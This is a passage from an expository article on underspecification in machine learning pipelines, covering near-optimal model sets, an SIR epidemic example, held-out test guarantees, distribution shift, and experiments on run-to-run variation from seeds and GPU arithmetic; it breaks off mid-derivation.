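# Underspecification in machine learning pipelines

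## What it means for a training pipeline to be underspecified

In machine learning, a training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the term this meaning, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later revised the preprint for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Underspecification matters in practice because a hospital that buys a diagnostic model sees its test score, but the same pipeline could have produced many other models with that score that would behave differently on the hospital's patients.

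### The parts of a pipeline

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the mole is a melanoma. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which engineers set by training the model rather than by hand. To train it, they collect examples with known answers and choose a loss, a formula that gives a larger number the further a prediction is from the right answer. They then run a program called an optimizer, which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples.

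Some choices in training are arbitrary. The parameters usually start at random values, and the optimizer goes through the examples in a shuffled order. A computer makes these choices using a pseudo-random sequence, and a number called the seed determines the sequence. The seed carries no information about the task, but the finished model depends on it. Statisticians who use machine learning inside their estimates call this "random seed dependence". *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) describes the same method giving a different result each time it is run on the same data, partly because of the learning algorithm and partly because the data is split at random.

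A large enough model can memorize its training examples, so a low loss on them doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore set aside a random portion of the examples before training and measure the model's accuracy on it, which is called the held-out test. Because both portions come from the same source, called the training distribution, held-out accuracy estimates how well the model does on further examples from that source.

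D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, lists its parts as the data, the preprocessing, the class of functions, the optimizer and the validation protocol. Validation is part of the pipeline because it determines which models are accepted.

### The near-optimal set

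Write $P$ for the training distribution, $\ell$ for the loss and $f$ for a model. The model's risk is its average loss over everything that $P$ could supply:

$$\mathrm{risk}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, so the held-out test serves as an estimate. D'Amour and colleagues write $F^*$ for the set of models that the pipeline could return with practically equal, near-optimal risk. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ to stand for "practically equal", that is

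$$F^* = \{\, f \text{ that the pipeline can return} : \mathrm{risk}(f) \le \mathrm{risk}_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A pipeline is underspecified when $F^*$ contains many distinct models. The 2022 abstract includes the word "distinct", which the 2020 abstract lacks. This word rules out harmless differences between models. For example, renumbering the internal units of a neural network gives a huge number of parameter settings that all produce the same output.

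Differences between the models in $F^*$ are a problem when they affect a property that a user needs, but not if they appear only on inputs that never come up. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. For example, the buyer of a mole classifier presumably wants it to work on both dark and light skin, and with future cameras. A pipeline validated by overall held-out accuracy enforces neither requirement. It may still return a model that meets both, but this can depend on the seed, the order of the data or the hardware.

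D'Amour and colleagues claim that underspecification is common in modern machine learning and that it is a main obstacle to training models that behave dependably in deployment. They report experiments in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, risk prediction from health records, and genomics. D'Amour and Heller state that changes as slight as a new seed produced substantial variation in every domain where the team tried them. This is good evidence that underspecification is common, although the team chose the domains, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is. The claim that it is a main obstacle is harder to establish. The experiments show that models from one pipeline vary in ways that matter, but not what share of real failures this variation causes compared with other factors, such as bad data or changes in the world.

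Underspecification is related to older ideas in mathematics and statistics. The equation $x + y = 10$ is underdetermined in the same way, because every point on a line solves it and the equation gives no reason to prefer (3, 7) over (9, 1). Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set", which *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes as a set of practically indistinguishable models. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the idea to Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that many models may explain the same data about equally well. An "underspecified prompt" is different, because the gap is in the wording of a request to a trained language model. Richter and Papadakis (2026) discuss an example in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, where the request is for the maximum of a list that mixes numbers and text.

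### An epidemic with two possible peaks

Epidemic forecasting shows the difficulty with two parameters in place of millions, and D'Amour and colleagues use it as their first illustration. The SIR model divides a population into the fraction still susceptible ($S$), the fraction infectious ($I$) and the fraction removed ($R$), meaning recovered with immunity or dead. It has two parameters. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious:

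$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1 and the middle equation shrinks to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Early infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the shape of the early curve depends on $\beta$ and $D$ only through that difference. Clum and Mixon (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, reach the same result from cumulative counts. Fitting $a + be^{ct}$ to the early totals gives the growth rate $c$, but any pair of $\beta$ and $D$ with that growth rate can also reproduce $a$ and $b$, because nobody knows how many of the people infected so far have already recovered.

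The later course depends on a different combination, the product $R_0 = \beta D$. This is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. Infections peak when $S$ has fallen to $1/R_0$, since after that each case leads to less than one new case. To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time, and integrate from a start with $S \approx 1$ and $I \approx 0$:

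$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 S}, \qquad I = 1 - S + \frac{\ln S}{R_0}, \qquad I_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

In *The SIR model of an epidemic*, Faris (2021) derives the same peak using only calculus. The two epidemics below were calculated for this report from these formulas and are not an example from the literature.

| | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
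| Transmission rate $\beta$, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period $D$, days | 10 | 2 |
| Growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, per day | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Reproduction number $R_0 = \beta D$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Peak share infectious | 1 − (1 + 1.099)/3 ≈ 30% | 1 − (1 + 0.336)/1.4 ≈ 4.5% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 51% |

If each epidemic starts with 10 infectious people in a city of a million, each has about 550 on day 20. Infections double every three and a half days in both, but the first peaks at 300,000 people infectious at once and the second at 45,000. The peak is what matters to a hospital planner because, as Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) note in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, it is directly related to clinical burden and pressure on health-care capacity.

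The forecast can be treated as a pipeline. An analyst has four weeks of case counts, sets aside a random fifth of the days, fits $\beta$ and $D$ to the rest, and checks the fit on the days set aside. The values in both columns of the table pass this check. The error is nearly the same for every pair with a growth rate of 0.2, so a fitting program that starts from a guess of ten infectious days will tend to stop near the first column, and one that starts from two days will tend to stop near the second. The starting guess plays the role of the seed. The analyst gets an excellent held-out score but doesn't know that the forecast of the peak is arbitrary.

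With equal numbers of infectious people, the second epidemic initially produces 2.3 times as many new cases a day as the first. But the level of the early curve depends on the product of $\beta$ and the initial number of infectious people. That number is usually unknown, as is the share of cases that are reported, and a wrong guess about either can make the two epidemics look the same in the early data.

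The curves also bend away from a pure exponential as susceptible people run out, and with perfect data this would be enough to recover both parameters. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) tested how much this helps when data are noisy. They simulated an outbreak with a true $R_0$ of 3 in a population of ten million, added random noise to the daily counts, fitted the model, and repeated this a thousand times. The estimates fell tightly along a line on which $\beta$ and the recovery rate $1/D$ rise together with a fixed difference. The fitted $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until over half the population had been infected. So it is a useful approximation to say that early counts fix only the growth rate. The best fit is unique, but very different parameter values fit almost as well, which is why $F^*$ is defined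 by practically equal performance rather than exact ties.

More data of the same kind does not help much. In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam (2026) studied a version of the SIR model with one more parameter, the order, which lets the epidemic's past influence its present course. They proved that when parameter sets share the same early growth rate and initial level, the statistical information that distinguishes them stays below a fixed bound however long the early phase lasts. In their simulations, a test rejected wrong values of the order in at most 5% of runs when the data stopped two weeks or more before the peak, and in 95% to 100% of runs once the data included the peak. Fits that were indistinguishable on the early data predicted peaks 75% apart.

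Information from another source can determine the reproduction number much faster. Since $R_0 = 1 + rD$, where $r$ is the growth rate and $D$ is how long patients stay infectious, a clinical study that measures $D$ is enough to calculate $R_0$. Without such a study, a wide range of values fits the same growth rate. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) finds that a growth rate of 1/28 per day is compatible with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5.

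### Structural failure

A lockdown in the sixth week would make both forecasts in the table wrong, since neither allows $\beta$ to change. D'Amour and colleagues call this different kind of failure structural, meaning that even the best model for the training distribution would be wrong in deployment because the two settings do not match.

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet surgical pen, and the ink then shows up in the photograph. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a neural network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The investigators photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. With ink, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, so false alarms rose from 17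 to 58. When the investigators cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network correctly cleared 97.2% of the harmless moles.

They suggest that ink was especially frequent in the training images of melanomas. If so, ink predicted melanoma in the training distribution, and a model that relied on it could reach a lower loss than one that ignored it. A held-out test on photographs from the same source would have favoured the model that relied on ink. Training with another seed would not help, because the problem is a mismatch between the data and the clinic.

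That suggests we can distinguish the two kinds of failure by training several models with the same pipeline, changing only the seed, and checking each for the failure. A structural failure should appear in all of them, because the training data favour the same wrong rule every time. If the models score alike on held-out data but the failure varies between them, the pipeline does not determine that behaviour. The ink study tested only one network, so the case for calling its failure structural is based on the argument about the training images, not on a comparison of retrained copies.

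The test is also more reliable when models differ across seeds than when they all fail alike. If they differ, the pipeline is underspecified in that respect. If they all fail alike, the failure may be structural, or the optimizer may consistently favor one of several adequate solutions. Suppose the shape of a mole and the ink around it were each enough to classify the training photographs. A model that ignored the ink would score just as well, but training might produce a model that relied on the ink from every starting point, because a patch of violet is easier to fit than an irregular border. The model that ignored the ink would belong to the Rashomon set of the whole class of functions, but this pipeline would never return it. An engineer who retrained the model ten times and saw the same failure each time might conclude that the problem was structural and collect thousands of new photographs,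 when a different optimizer or an added constraint on training could have been enough.

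## What a held-out test can and cannot guarantee

Every model in $F^*$ passes the held-out test, and passing proves something about a model's accuracy on the training distribution, regardless of its architecture or training method.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Take one fixed model, and let $a$ be its true accuracy on $P$. An engineer runs the model on $n$ test examples and gets a measured accuracy $\hat a$. Each example counts as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, so $\hat a$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how likely $\hat a$ is to be far from $a$:

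$$\Pr\big(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that scores 95.0% on the test has a true accuracy on $P$ between 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the held-out guarantee from this inequality in a few lines. The inequality doesn't include the number of parameters, so the guarantee holds for a huge network as well as for a model with two parameters.

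The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The engineer fixes the model before looking at the test examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that reusing the test data to choose a model invalidates the guarantee. Testing 100 models that were all fixed in advance only widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points. But if later choices depend on earlier scores, the bias from $k$ models can be as large as $\sqrt{k/n}$, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which is ten points in this case.
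- The test examples are independent of each other and of the training examples. Two slices of one patient's brain scan, one in each set, violate this.
- The examples that matter to the user come from $P$.

Engineers can satisfy the first two conditions with care, but deployment breaks the third because a new hospital has different patients, cameras and practices. Even on $P$, the guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a model with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of patients.

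### Why nearly equal scores can hide a large difference

Let $f$ and $g$ be two models that give the same prediction everywhere except on a set $A$ of inputs. Outside $A$ they are right or wrong together, so only $A$ contributes to the difference between their accuracies:

$$\big|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_P(g)\big| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mathbf{1}_{f\text{ right}} - \mathbf{1}_{g\text{ right}})\,\mathbf{1}_A\big]\Big| \le P(A).$$

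Under any other distribution $Q$, the accuracies of $f$ and $g$ also differ by at most $Q(A)$. If $A$ has probability 0.01 in training, their held-out accuracies differ by at most 1 percentage point. If $A$ has probability 0.4 in deployment, their accuracies there can differ by up to 40 points, which happens when one model is right on all of $A$ and the other is wrong on all of it.

Suppose $f$ has 95% accuracy on $P$ and is right on all of $A$, while $g$ has 94% accuracy on $P$ and is wrong on all of $A$. If deployment changes only how often inputs from $A$ appear, $f$'s accuracy rises to 97% and $g$'s falls to 57%.

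An engineer who compared the two models example by example could detect the one-point difference, since about 100 of 10,000 test examples would fall in $A$ and $f$ would be right on all of them. She might still treat the models as equivalent, because one point looks unimportant. If $A$ is rarer, the test set may contain no examples from it. When the probability of $A$ is 1 in 10,000, this happens with 37% of test sets of 10,000 examples.

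The difference on $P$ can also be exactly zero. Suppose every training photograph of a melanoma shows a mole with an irregular border and a ruler beside it, and photographs of harmless moles show neither. A rule based on the border and a rule based on the ruler would then classify these photographs identically.

| Irregular border ($x_1$) | Ruler ($x_2$) | Truth | Border rule | Ruler rule | Share in training | Share in deployment |
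| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | 50% | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | harmless | harmless | harmless | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | melanoma | melanoma | harmless | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | harmless | harmless | melanoma | 0% | 20% |

Both rules fit all the training data and score 100% on any held-out portion of it. In deployment, the border rule still scores 100%, but the ruler rule scores 60%.

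A very small model shows how training ends up with one of them. Let it compute the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predict melanoma when the score is above ½, and train it by gradient descent on the squared error. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference $c = w_1 - w_2$ never moves from its starting value. Training ends at $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so

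$$w_1 = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

The model follows the border rule if $c$ is positive and the ruler rule if $c$ is negative. The random starting weights determine $c$, so the seed determines which patients the model will get wrong.

### More data, cross-validation and tuning

A million more photographs from the same source would not change $c$, because each has $x_1 = x_2$. They would only give more precise estimates of two equal accuracies. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes this as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for cases where some combinations of features never occur, so nobody can separate the features' effects. When $A$ is rare but not impossible, more data helps, but slowly. At $P(A) = 0.01$, only one new example in a hundred helps to choose between $f$ and $g$.

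Cross-validation splits the data several times, trains on one part and tests on the rest, and averages the results. This makes the estimate less dependent on any one split, but every part still comes from $P$, and both rules score 100% in all of them. Tuning the hyperparameters has a similar limit. A different learning rate changes how fast the weights reach $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, but not $c$. A penalty on large weights does shrink $c$, but this moves the model towards giving both kinds of mismatched photograph the same score, although only one kind shows melanomas. Tuning can change which model comes out, but held-out accuracy is no basis for choosing between the settings.

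Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much cross-validation can overstate a classifier's performance on new datasets. He trained classifiers to detect malicious requests to language models, using 18 datasets. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their requests correctly just by recognizing the dataset. For one classifier, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and a held-out test gave 0.997. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one.) When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912.

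Splitting by dataset helps because it makes the test resemble the intended use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises deciding first what will be new at deployment, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and then splitting the data by that unit. Leaving out one hospital at a time estimates performance at an unseen hospital, though the estimate is very uncertain when there are few hospitals.

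To choose between the two mole rules, the engineer needs photographs in which the mole's border and the presence or absence of a ruler lead to different predictions. A clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole could supply them, or staff could photograph each mole with and without a ruler. If the labels are reliable, one such photograph is enough to show that one of the rules is wrong.

### The classical bound

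Learning theory does have a guarantee for the case where deployment differs from training. A model's accuracy is the probability of the event that its prediction is right. The total variation distance $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It follows at once that

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \le d(P,Q).$$

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the bound in this form. In the example of $f$ and $g$, the distance $d(P,Q)$ is 0.39, so the bound allows a deployment accuracy from 56% to 100% for $f$ and from 55% to 100% for $g$. The worst case is realistic, since $g$ actually falls to 57%. But the bound can't rank the two models, because $d(P,Q)$ is the same for every model.

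Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, identify two other drawbacks of such a distance. It cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes events unrelated to the errors of the models under study. They replace it with a distance based only on sets of inputs where two models from the chosen class disagree. Engineers can approximate this distance by training a classifier to tell unlabelled training inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. But $A$ is one of these sets, so the new bound still allows a drop of at least 39 points, and it too is the same for every model in the class.

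Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% held-out accuracy on tissue slides scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. On many other datasets, accuracy under shift closely tracked held-out accuracy, though the two were not equal. They derive this pattern for simple Gaussian data, but no bound based on the distance between distributions predicts it.

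### Random features

The two mole rules are a constructed case, and one might hope that large models trained on plentiful, varied inputs would settle on nearly the same function. D'Amour and colleagues calculated what happens in a simplified neural network called a random features model. It has one hidden layer of $N$ units, and its output is

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first-layer weights $W$ are random and never change, and training sets only $\theta$. The inputs are random vectors of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the right answer is a linear function $\beta_0^{\mathsf T}x$ without noise. When $N$ is larger than the number $n$ of training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit all the examples exactly. The pipeline takes the smallest one, which is also where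 gradient descent arrives if it starts from zero. The only arbitrary choice left is the draw of $W$, which plays the part of the seed.

The calculation lets $n$, $N$ and $d$ grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, the held-out risk depends on the proportions, on $\sigma$ and on the size of $\beta_0$, but not on the particular draw of $W$, because the randomness averages out over so many units. Two independent draws of $W$ therefore have the same risk $R$.

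To see how different the two models are, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their errors, meaning prediction minus right answer. The mean squared difference between their predictions is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_1-h_2)^2\big] = 2R - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2].$$

If both models made the same errors, $S$ would be zero. In the calculation, $S$ is close to $2R$ over a wide range of network sizes, so $\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2]$ is close to zero. D'Amour and colleagues call the two predictors nearly as orthogonal as they can be, though strictly this describes their errors, since both models approximate the same target.

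Each model therefore has its own weakness. Its predictions depend on the input partly along $\beta_0$, as they should, and partly along a stray direction that varies with $W$. If we add a fixed vector to every test input, pointing along one model's stray direction and perpendicular to $\beta_0$, the right answers stay the same, but that model's predictions all shift the same way, and its risk grows with the square of the vector's length. The stray direction of a model with an independent $W$ overlaps little with the added vector. In simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, a vector much shorter than the inputs roughly tripled the targeted model's risk and barely changed the other's, in line with the formulas.

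Constructing this shift requires knowing the model's weights, so the result proves that a harmful shift exists for each model but doesn't show that a hospital is likely to produce it. Almost every other model from the pipeline would do well on the shifted data, so engineers can't rule out this failure in one model by testing another.

### What several training sources can guarantee

Data from several hospitals might rule out more of the bad models. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, asked what data from $k$ well-resourced hospitals can guarantee at a rural hospital that contributed none. They assume no similarity between the rural hospital and the others, only that some model in the class has error at most $\alpha$ at all $k$ of them. Each hospital eliminates the models whose error there exceeds a threshold $\beta$, somewhat higher than $\alpha$. The data can't be used to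 rank the remaining models at the rural hospital, so the guarantee is that the chosen model will do about as well there as the worst of them, or better. If all $k$ hospitals put rulers beside melanomas and nowhere else, a model that predicts melanoma whenever it detects a ruler won't be eliminated, and the guarantee will be very weak.

Even this takes a lot of data. The number of examples needed grows like $kd$, where $d$ now stands for the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. If survivors may fail at a small fraction of the hospitals, such as 1%, the number grows only like $d$ and no longer depends on $k$. But in the mole example with 100 hospitals, a ruler rule that fails at only one of them could then survive, even though that hospital is the only one whose data separate the two rules.

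Dwork and colleagues also prove that a small labelled sample from the new hospital does not reduce the worst-case amount of data needed from the other hospitals, unless the sample is large enough to train on by itself. The worst case in the proof involves a flexible class with very many candidate rules, so a few mismatched photographs can still be enough to choose between two rules.

### Six brain-scan models

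Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six models of different designs on a public collection of brain scans to identify which of three kinds of tumor a scan showed, if any. On 1,600 held-out images, their accuracies ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. On 1,675 images from a separate dataset, which its publishers attribute to a hospital in Bangladesh, accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly.

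Any two of the six models disagreed on less than 5% of the held-out images. On the new images, the best and worst models must have disagreed on at least 17%, because their accuracies differed by 17 percentage points. A team choosing by validation accuracy would have picked the model that did worst on the new images, since it had the highest validation accuracy. The model that did best on the new images had tied for the lowest validation accuracy.

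The held-out images also overlapped with the training data. Asare found that 36% of them had a near-duplicate in the training folder, and that of 305 images traceable to a patient, 296 came from patients who also had scans in that folder. On the 773 images with no known overlap, every model scored about four points lower, but the accuracies, 90.3% to 91.7%, were still too close to distinguish the models. Asare trained each design with a single seed, so the experiment can't show how much of the spread in accuracy on the new images came from the designs and how much from chance.

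## Retraining the same model: where the differences between runs come from

To separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of chance, which Asare's single runs couldn't do, an engineer has to run the same pipeline many times. A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data, which training takes in small batches and usually reshuffles before each epoch (one pass through the training set). Three other things can also differ from run to run:

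- Data augmentation: the program alters training examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph, to make the training set more varied.
- Dropout and similar methods: the program switches off random units at each step, which discourages memorization.
- Low-level arithmetic: a GPU, the kind of chip on which most large models train, may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

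*Randomness in Neural Network Training*, by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, divides the differences between runs into implementation noise, which comes from low-level arithmetic, and algorithmic noise, which comes from all the other sources. A seed controls only the algorithmic noise.

### Why the same seed can give different models

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common number format that keeps about seven significant digits. Adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ gives $10^8$, because rounding removes the small number, and subtracting $10^8$ then leaves 0. Subtracting $10^8$ from itself first and then adding $10^{-6}$ gives the correct result, $10^{-6}$.

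Training consists largely of sums whose results can depend on the order of addition. To calculate how to change each weight, a GPU divides the work among many processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing, which the random seed doesn't control. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one such computation ten times on identical inputs, the largest deviation in the result averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, but it was exactly zero when the order of addition was fixed.

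Fixing the seeds can be enough to make training runs identical on a CPU. In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) got identical results from 50 CPU runs with the same seeds. On GPUs, an engineer usually has to change other settings too. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training of language models, tells users to uninstall one software library, turn on deterministic modes in two others and set several environment variables.

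The order of the training images can affect a model's predictions even on a deterministic chip. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small networks on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, with all 50,000 training images in a single batch. Mathematically, the order of images within that batch is irrelevant because the program adds up all their contributions. The networks still made different predictions because shuffling the images changed the order of the additions.

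### Varying one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source matters. They gave each source its own seed and, for each one, trained 100 networks in which only that seed changed. GPU arithmetic has no seed, so they turned on its deterministic mode while varying the other sources and turned it off to measure the effect of GPU arithmetic itself.

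The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. The 14-layer network trained for 500 epochs and reached about 90% accuracy. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) of test accuracy over the 100 runs and the average disagreement between pairs of runs.

| What changed between runs | SD of accuracy, points | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
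| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Two further combinations of sources gave SDs of 0.21 and 0.22. If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and the SD with all four would be about 0.47. The actual SD was 0.26, only slightly more than with any one source alone.

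Comparing accuracy also misses most of the difference between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.26 points, two runs typically differ by about 37 correct answers out of 10,000, but they give different predictions on about 1,070 images. In a small language model, where the random operations included dropout, Summers and Dinneen again found that each source of randomness had nearly the same effect, producing about 17% disagreement between runs.

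### Changing a single bit

The experiment in the last row of the table explains the other rows. Summers and Dinneen trained a network deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

The two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, 33.45% and 31.12% after two, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. By the end of training both were close to 90%, but they were different models. When Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times, changing a random weight each time, two runs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, about as much as two runs with different initial weights.

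Each source of randomness produces about the same amount of variation between runs, because it only has to alter the weights slightly. Training then amplifies the difference until the networks are about as far apart as any two runs of the pipeline. Adding a second source therefore increases the variation very little, and removing some sources barely reduces it if any remain.

Changing one bit left all of a linear model's test predictions the same, but a network with a single hidden layer had an accuracy SD of up to 0.28 points. Instability and underspecification are separate properties. The mole classifier with two weights, for example, was underspecified, since the sign of $c$ decided which rule it followed, but it wasn't unstable. Training never amplified $c$, so a one-bit change would have mattered only if $c$ had been almost exactly zero.

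The one-bit result depends on how long training lasts. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, against 5.19% for networks with different seeds. After short training, they disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5%, against about 8.5% for different seeds. The sources of randomness also had partly separate effects in short runs. At four epochs, varying only the initial weights gave an SD of 0.38 points, against 0.45 when everything varied. This may be why earlier studies, which Jordan reviews, disagree about whether initial weights or data order matter more. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), an informal test on a small language model, found that initial weights mattered much more than randomness during training,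 but it used only seven extra runs, which is weak evidence.

Studies agree less about when in training the sensitivity ends. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 epochs before letting a source of randomness vary, and the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when it varied from the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that sensitivity falls rapidly during training. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and no other noise. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change made later did not.

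The two experiments measure different things. Summers and Dinneen left the noise on for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues made one change, and they judged divergence mainly by whether the loss rises on a straight line between the two sets of weights. Two networks can show no such rise and still disagree on some inputs.

### How much of the spread in accuracy is real

A run that scores 0.5 points higher than another may not have produced a better model. Jordan tested this by training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest, 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

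Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The run with the highest score on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Seeds that happened to score well on one set of images therefore had almost no advantage on new images from the same source.

To see why, write $\mathrm{err}(h)$ for the true error rate of a trained model $h$ on the training distribution, $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ for its error rate on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $e_x(h)$ for a number that is 1 if $h$ is wrong on example $x$ and 0 otherwise. Jordan shows that, averaged over possible test sets, the variance between runs splits into two parts:

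$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h))\big] = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}(h)) + \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(e_x(h))\big].$$

The measured differences between runs come partly from real variation in quality and partly from the limited size of the test set. Different runs get different examples wrong, and a finite test set happens to contain more of one run's mistakes than another's.

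For a task with two classes, Jordan proves that the second part equals $\mathrm{err}/2n$, where $\mathrm{err}$ is the pipeline's average error rate. The proof assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among inputs that 30% of runs classify as positive, 30% are positive, and likewise for every other percentage. Earlier research had found this to be approximately true of neural networks.

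The argument is short. Take the inputs that a share $q$ of runs classify as positive. By calibration, a share $q$ of them are positive. A randomly chosen run misses a positive with probability $1-q$ and gets a negative wrong with probability $q$, so the error rate on these inputs is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Whether a run gets any one of these inputs right is like a coin toss with variance $q(1-q)$, which is half the error rate on these inputs. Averaging over all values of $q$ and dividing by $n$ gives $\mathrm{err}/2n$.

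For a diagnostic model with a 5% error rate and 1,000 test patients, this part alone gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/2000}$, or 0.5 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two seeds is not unusual. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it closely predicted the observed spread ($R^2 = 0.996$). With $k$ classes, the theorem gives only a lower bound of $\mathrm{err}/nk$ on the total variance.

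The theorem doesn't show that real variation is small. Jordan estimated that separately, by measuring how often each example's outcome changed between runs and subtracting this noise from the observed variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h)) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_h(e_{x_i}(h))\Big).$$

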